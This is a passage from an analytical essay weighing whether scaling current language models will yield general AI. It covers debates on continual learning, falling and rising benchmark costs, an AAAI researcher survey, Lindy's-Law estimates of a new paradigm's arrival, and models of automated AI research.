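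The ARC-AGI-3 results slightly support the commenter's case. A model playing an unfamiliar game has to work out the rules and remember them, and keeping its earlier reasoning evidently helps. However, a puzzle game involves far fewer interlocking ideas than a branch of mathematics. Long time horizons are also weak evidence against Byrnes. He thinks someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century nonstop, could do METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new.

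Other readers cited experiments in which a network seemed to have learned how to learn. In one, a transformer trained on another program's learning history improved faster than that program. Byrnes objected that the transformer had probably seen the program's later, more successful games and copied the strategy, and the reader who cited the experiment conceded the point. Byrnes suggested ending the training record before the program finished improving, to see whether the transformer would keep improving alone. Another reader reported a small success of this kind, in which a network imitated a standard rule for choosing among slot machines over 50 steps and then kept learning correctly up to the hundredth. That rule needs little more than counts and averages, so the result does not show that a network could learn to build new concepts this way.

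Changing the weights directly may be more promising. In February 2026 Sakana AI presented a network that turns a document into a small set of weight changes for a language model, without the usual slow training. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning, which for him means open-ended growth in understanding. He does expect somebody to invent real continual learning, and he says it will look like ordinary code that updates weights, perhaps by gradient descent. If so, the largest gap in current systems might close without a change of paradigm. But Byrnes doubts that language models could be the starting point, because he thinks a closed group of them could never invent useful concepts and train those concepts into their own weights.

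### Cheaper answers and dearer records

If current methods can get there, cost may still decide when. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured what it costs to run models on three benchmarks. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted

log(price of run) = constant + a × score + b × time

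with the scores on a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. The value of b shows how fast the price of a fixed score changes. For models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the results were:

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× |
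| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 4.7× | 0.7–32.2× |

The software estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its interval includes rising prices. Competition also lowers prices, so Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which sell for little more than they cost to run because any company can host them. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware explains part of that drop, leaving a roughly threefold annual saving from better algorithms.

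Over the same period, the price of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible. If the price of each unit of computation falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the total price rises tenfold. On GPQA-Diamond, about half of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending. Spending made much less difference in mathematics and software.

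Together, the trends imply that the newest abilities are much more expensive than those of a year earlier. If last year's best performance now costs a fifth of what it did when it was new, and this year's best costs three times that original price, then this year's best costs 15 times as much as last year's does now. With the upper figures, a tenfold fall and an 18-fold rise, it costs 180 times as much.

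Chollet's original puzzles are an extreme example of how quickly the premium can disappear. In December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to run its o3 model at a high setting. Less than two years later, leading models cost less than $1.48 per puzzle to run, at least 2,000 times less. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost per task against score so readers can see how much a developer paid for a result.

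Inefficiency could still keep current methods from reaching general intelligence first if costs at the frontier grew faster than budgets. If the $26,000 cost of Astra's run grew tenfold a year as the tests got harder, a comparable run would cost $26 million after three years. An AI company could afford that for a test but not for every customer's question.

### What researchers expected

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. The panel asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce general AI, and 76 per cent of respondents said "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey as a whole had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics.

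The wording can be read in different ways. Somebody who thought general AI would need continual learning could have answered "very unlikely" while still expecting large networks trained by gradient descent to succeed. The panel also did not ask whether any rival would be ready sooner, and a respondent might have thought scaling unlikely to work but still more promising than any alternative. The answers are good evidence that most of these researchers doubted simple scaling in early 2025, but they predate the 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3 and in mathematics, so they are a poor guide to what the researchers would say now. Professional AI forecasters have moved the other way. *AI #190* noted that by October 2026, forecasts of how long AI would take to start improving itself were still getting shorter.

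### What laboratories would do if scaling stalled

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that even a real barrier might cause little delay. He begins with Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. In a common form, if a situation has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within another s years is

s ÷ (T + s)

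Alexander dates the transformer to 2017, nine years before he wrote. On that basis, an equally important invention has an even chance of arriving within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the figures are sixteen years and about five. He thinks the waits will be shorter because the number of researchers has grown enormously and AI will help. Exploiting the new idea should also take less time than the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, since developers spent most of those years building up to a scale they have now reached.

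The answer depends on how deep a change general AI needs. Hooker dates backpropagation to 1963, so the same formula gives a one-in-four chance of a replacement for it within 21 years and an even chance within 63. Alexander's short waits therefore fit LeCun's proposals, which keep gradient descent, much better than they fit Byrnes's. The formula uses only the time that has passed, so a promising laboratory result or a string of failures wouldn't change its estimate.

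Alexander also argues that developers have no reason to gamble on anything else while language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stopped working, he says, they would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had, find one that worked, and carry on from where language models had stopped. On his view, a forecaster could extrapolate current progress even if language models never became generally intelligent.

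This is plausible for world models or text diffusion, which already run on the labs' chips. A few months seems optimistic for a less familiar method, which would need years of tuning before anyone could judge it fairly. Labs also can't test an algorithm that hasn't been discovered yet. If Alexander is right, today's leading companies may well build general AI first, but with a different method from the one they use now.

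### Could language models find their own successor?

Some people expect AI systems to discover the next paradigm themselves, which would make it a continuation of present progress. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes doubts that this will happen, because he expects language models to help researchers in much the way that Google and programming libraries do. He adds that he wouldn't much care if it did, since his concern is the danger after the new paradigm arrives. That makes sense for someone choosing what to study, but it gives no reason to think that language models will fail to discover the paradigm. If they did invent a far more efficient successor, that would support Byrnes's claim that a better algorithm exists, but it would also show that he had underestimated language models.

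Companies' own figures suggest that AI already contributes much more to AI research than a search engine does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February, although the company used its own models to rate this. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and they had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

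Completing well-defined tasks is very different from developing a new theory of learning. But the commenter who defended notes as a substitute for weight changes pointed out that AI research may not need many new concepts, because statistics and machine learning already have well-developed ones and many easy improvements remain. This supports the idea that language models could improve language models. Finding Byrnes's algorithm would presumably require more conceptual invention, which he thinks language models lack.

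Tadepalli asks whether such improvement could sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. If AI systems can do more kinds of research but get no more work out of each chip, they spread the same chips over more tasks. If they get more work out of each chip but can't take on new kinds of task, the work left to people limits progress. Tadepalli therefore calculates one return for capability and another for efficiency. Each return is the number of times that quantity doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed 1.

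Recent trends give a return of 3.45 for capability (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Efficiency was weaker than capability in 80 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Progress sustained itself in 49 per cent of all the simulations, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest efficiency gains and none of the fifth with the slowest. A wasteful method may therefore be good enough to automate much of AI research but still too wasteful to make progress sustain itself.

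The model covers only the computation that runs the automated researchers, not the chips needed to train new systems and test ideas. A shortage of those chips could slow progress further, and would most affect research into ever larger language models. If Byrnes is right that experiments on a brain-like system need very little computation, automated researchers could search for a successor without running short of chips, provided they can think of what to try.
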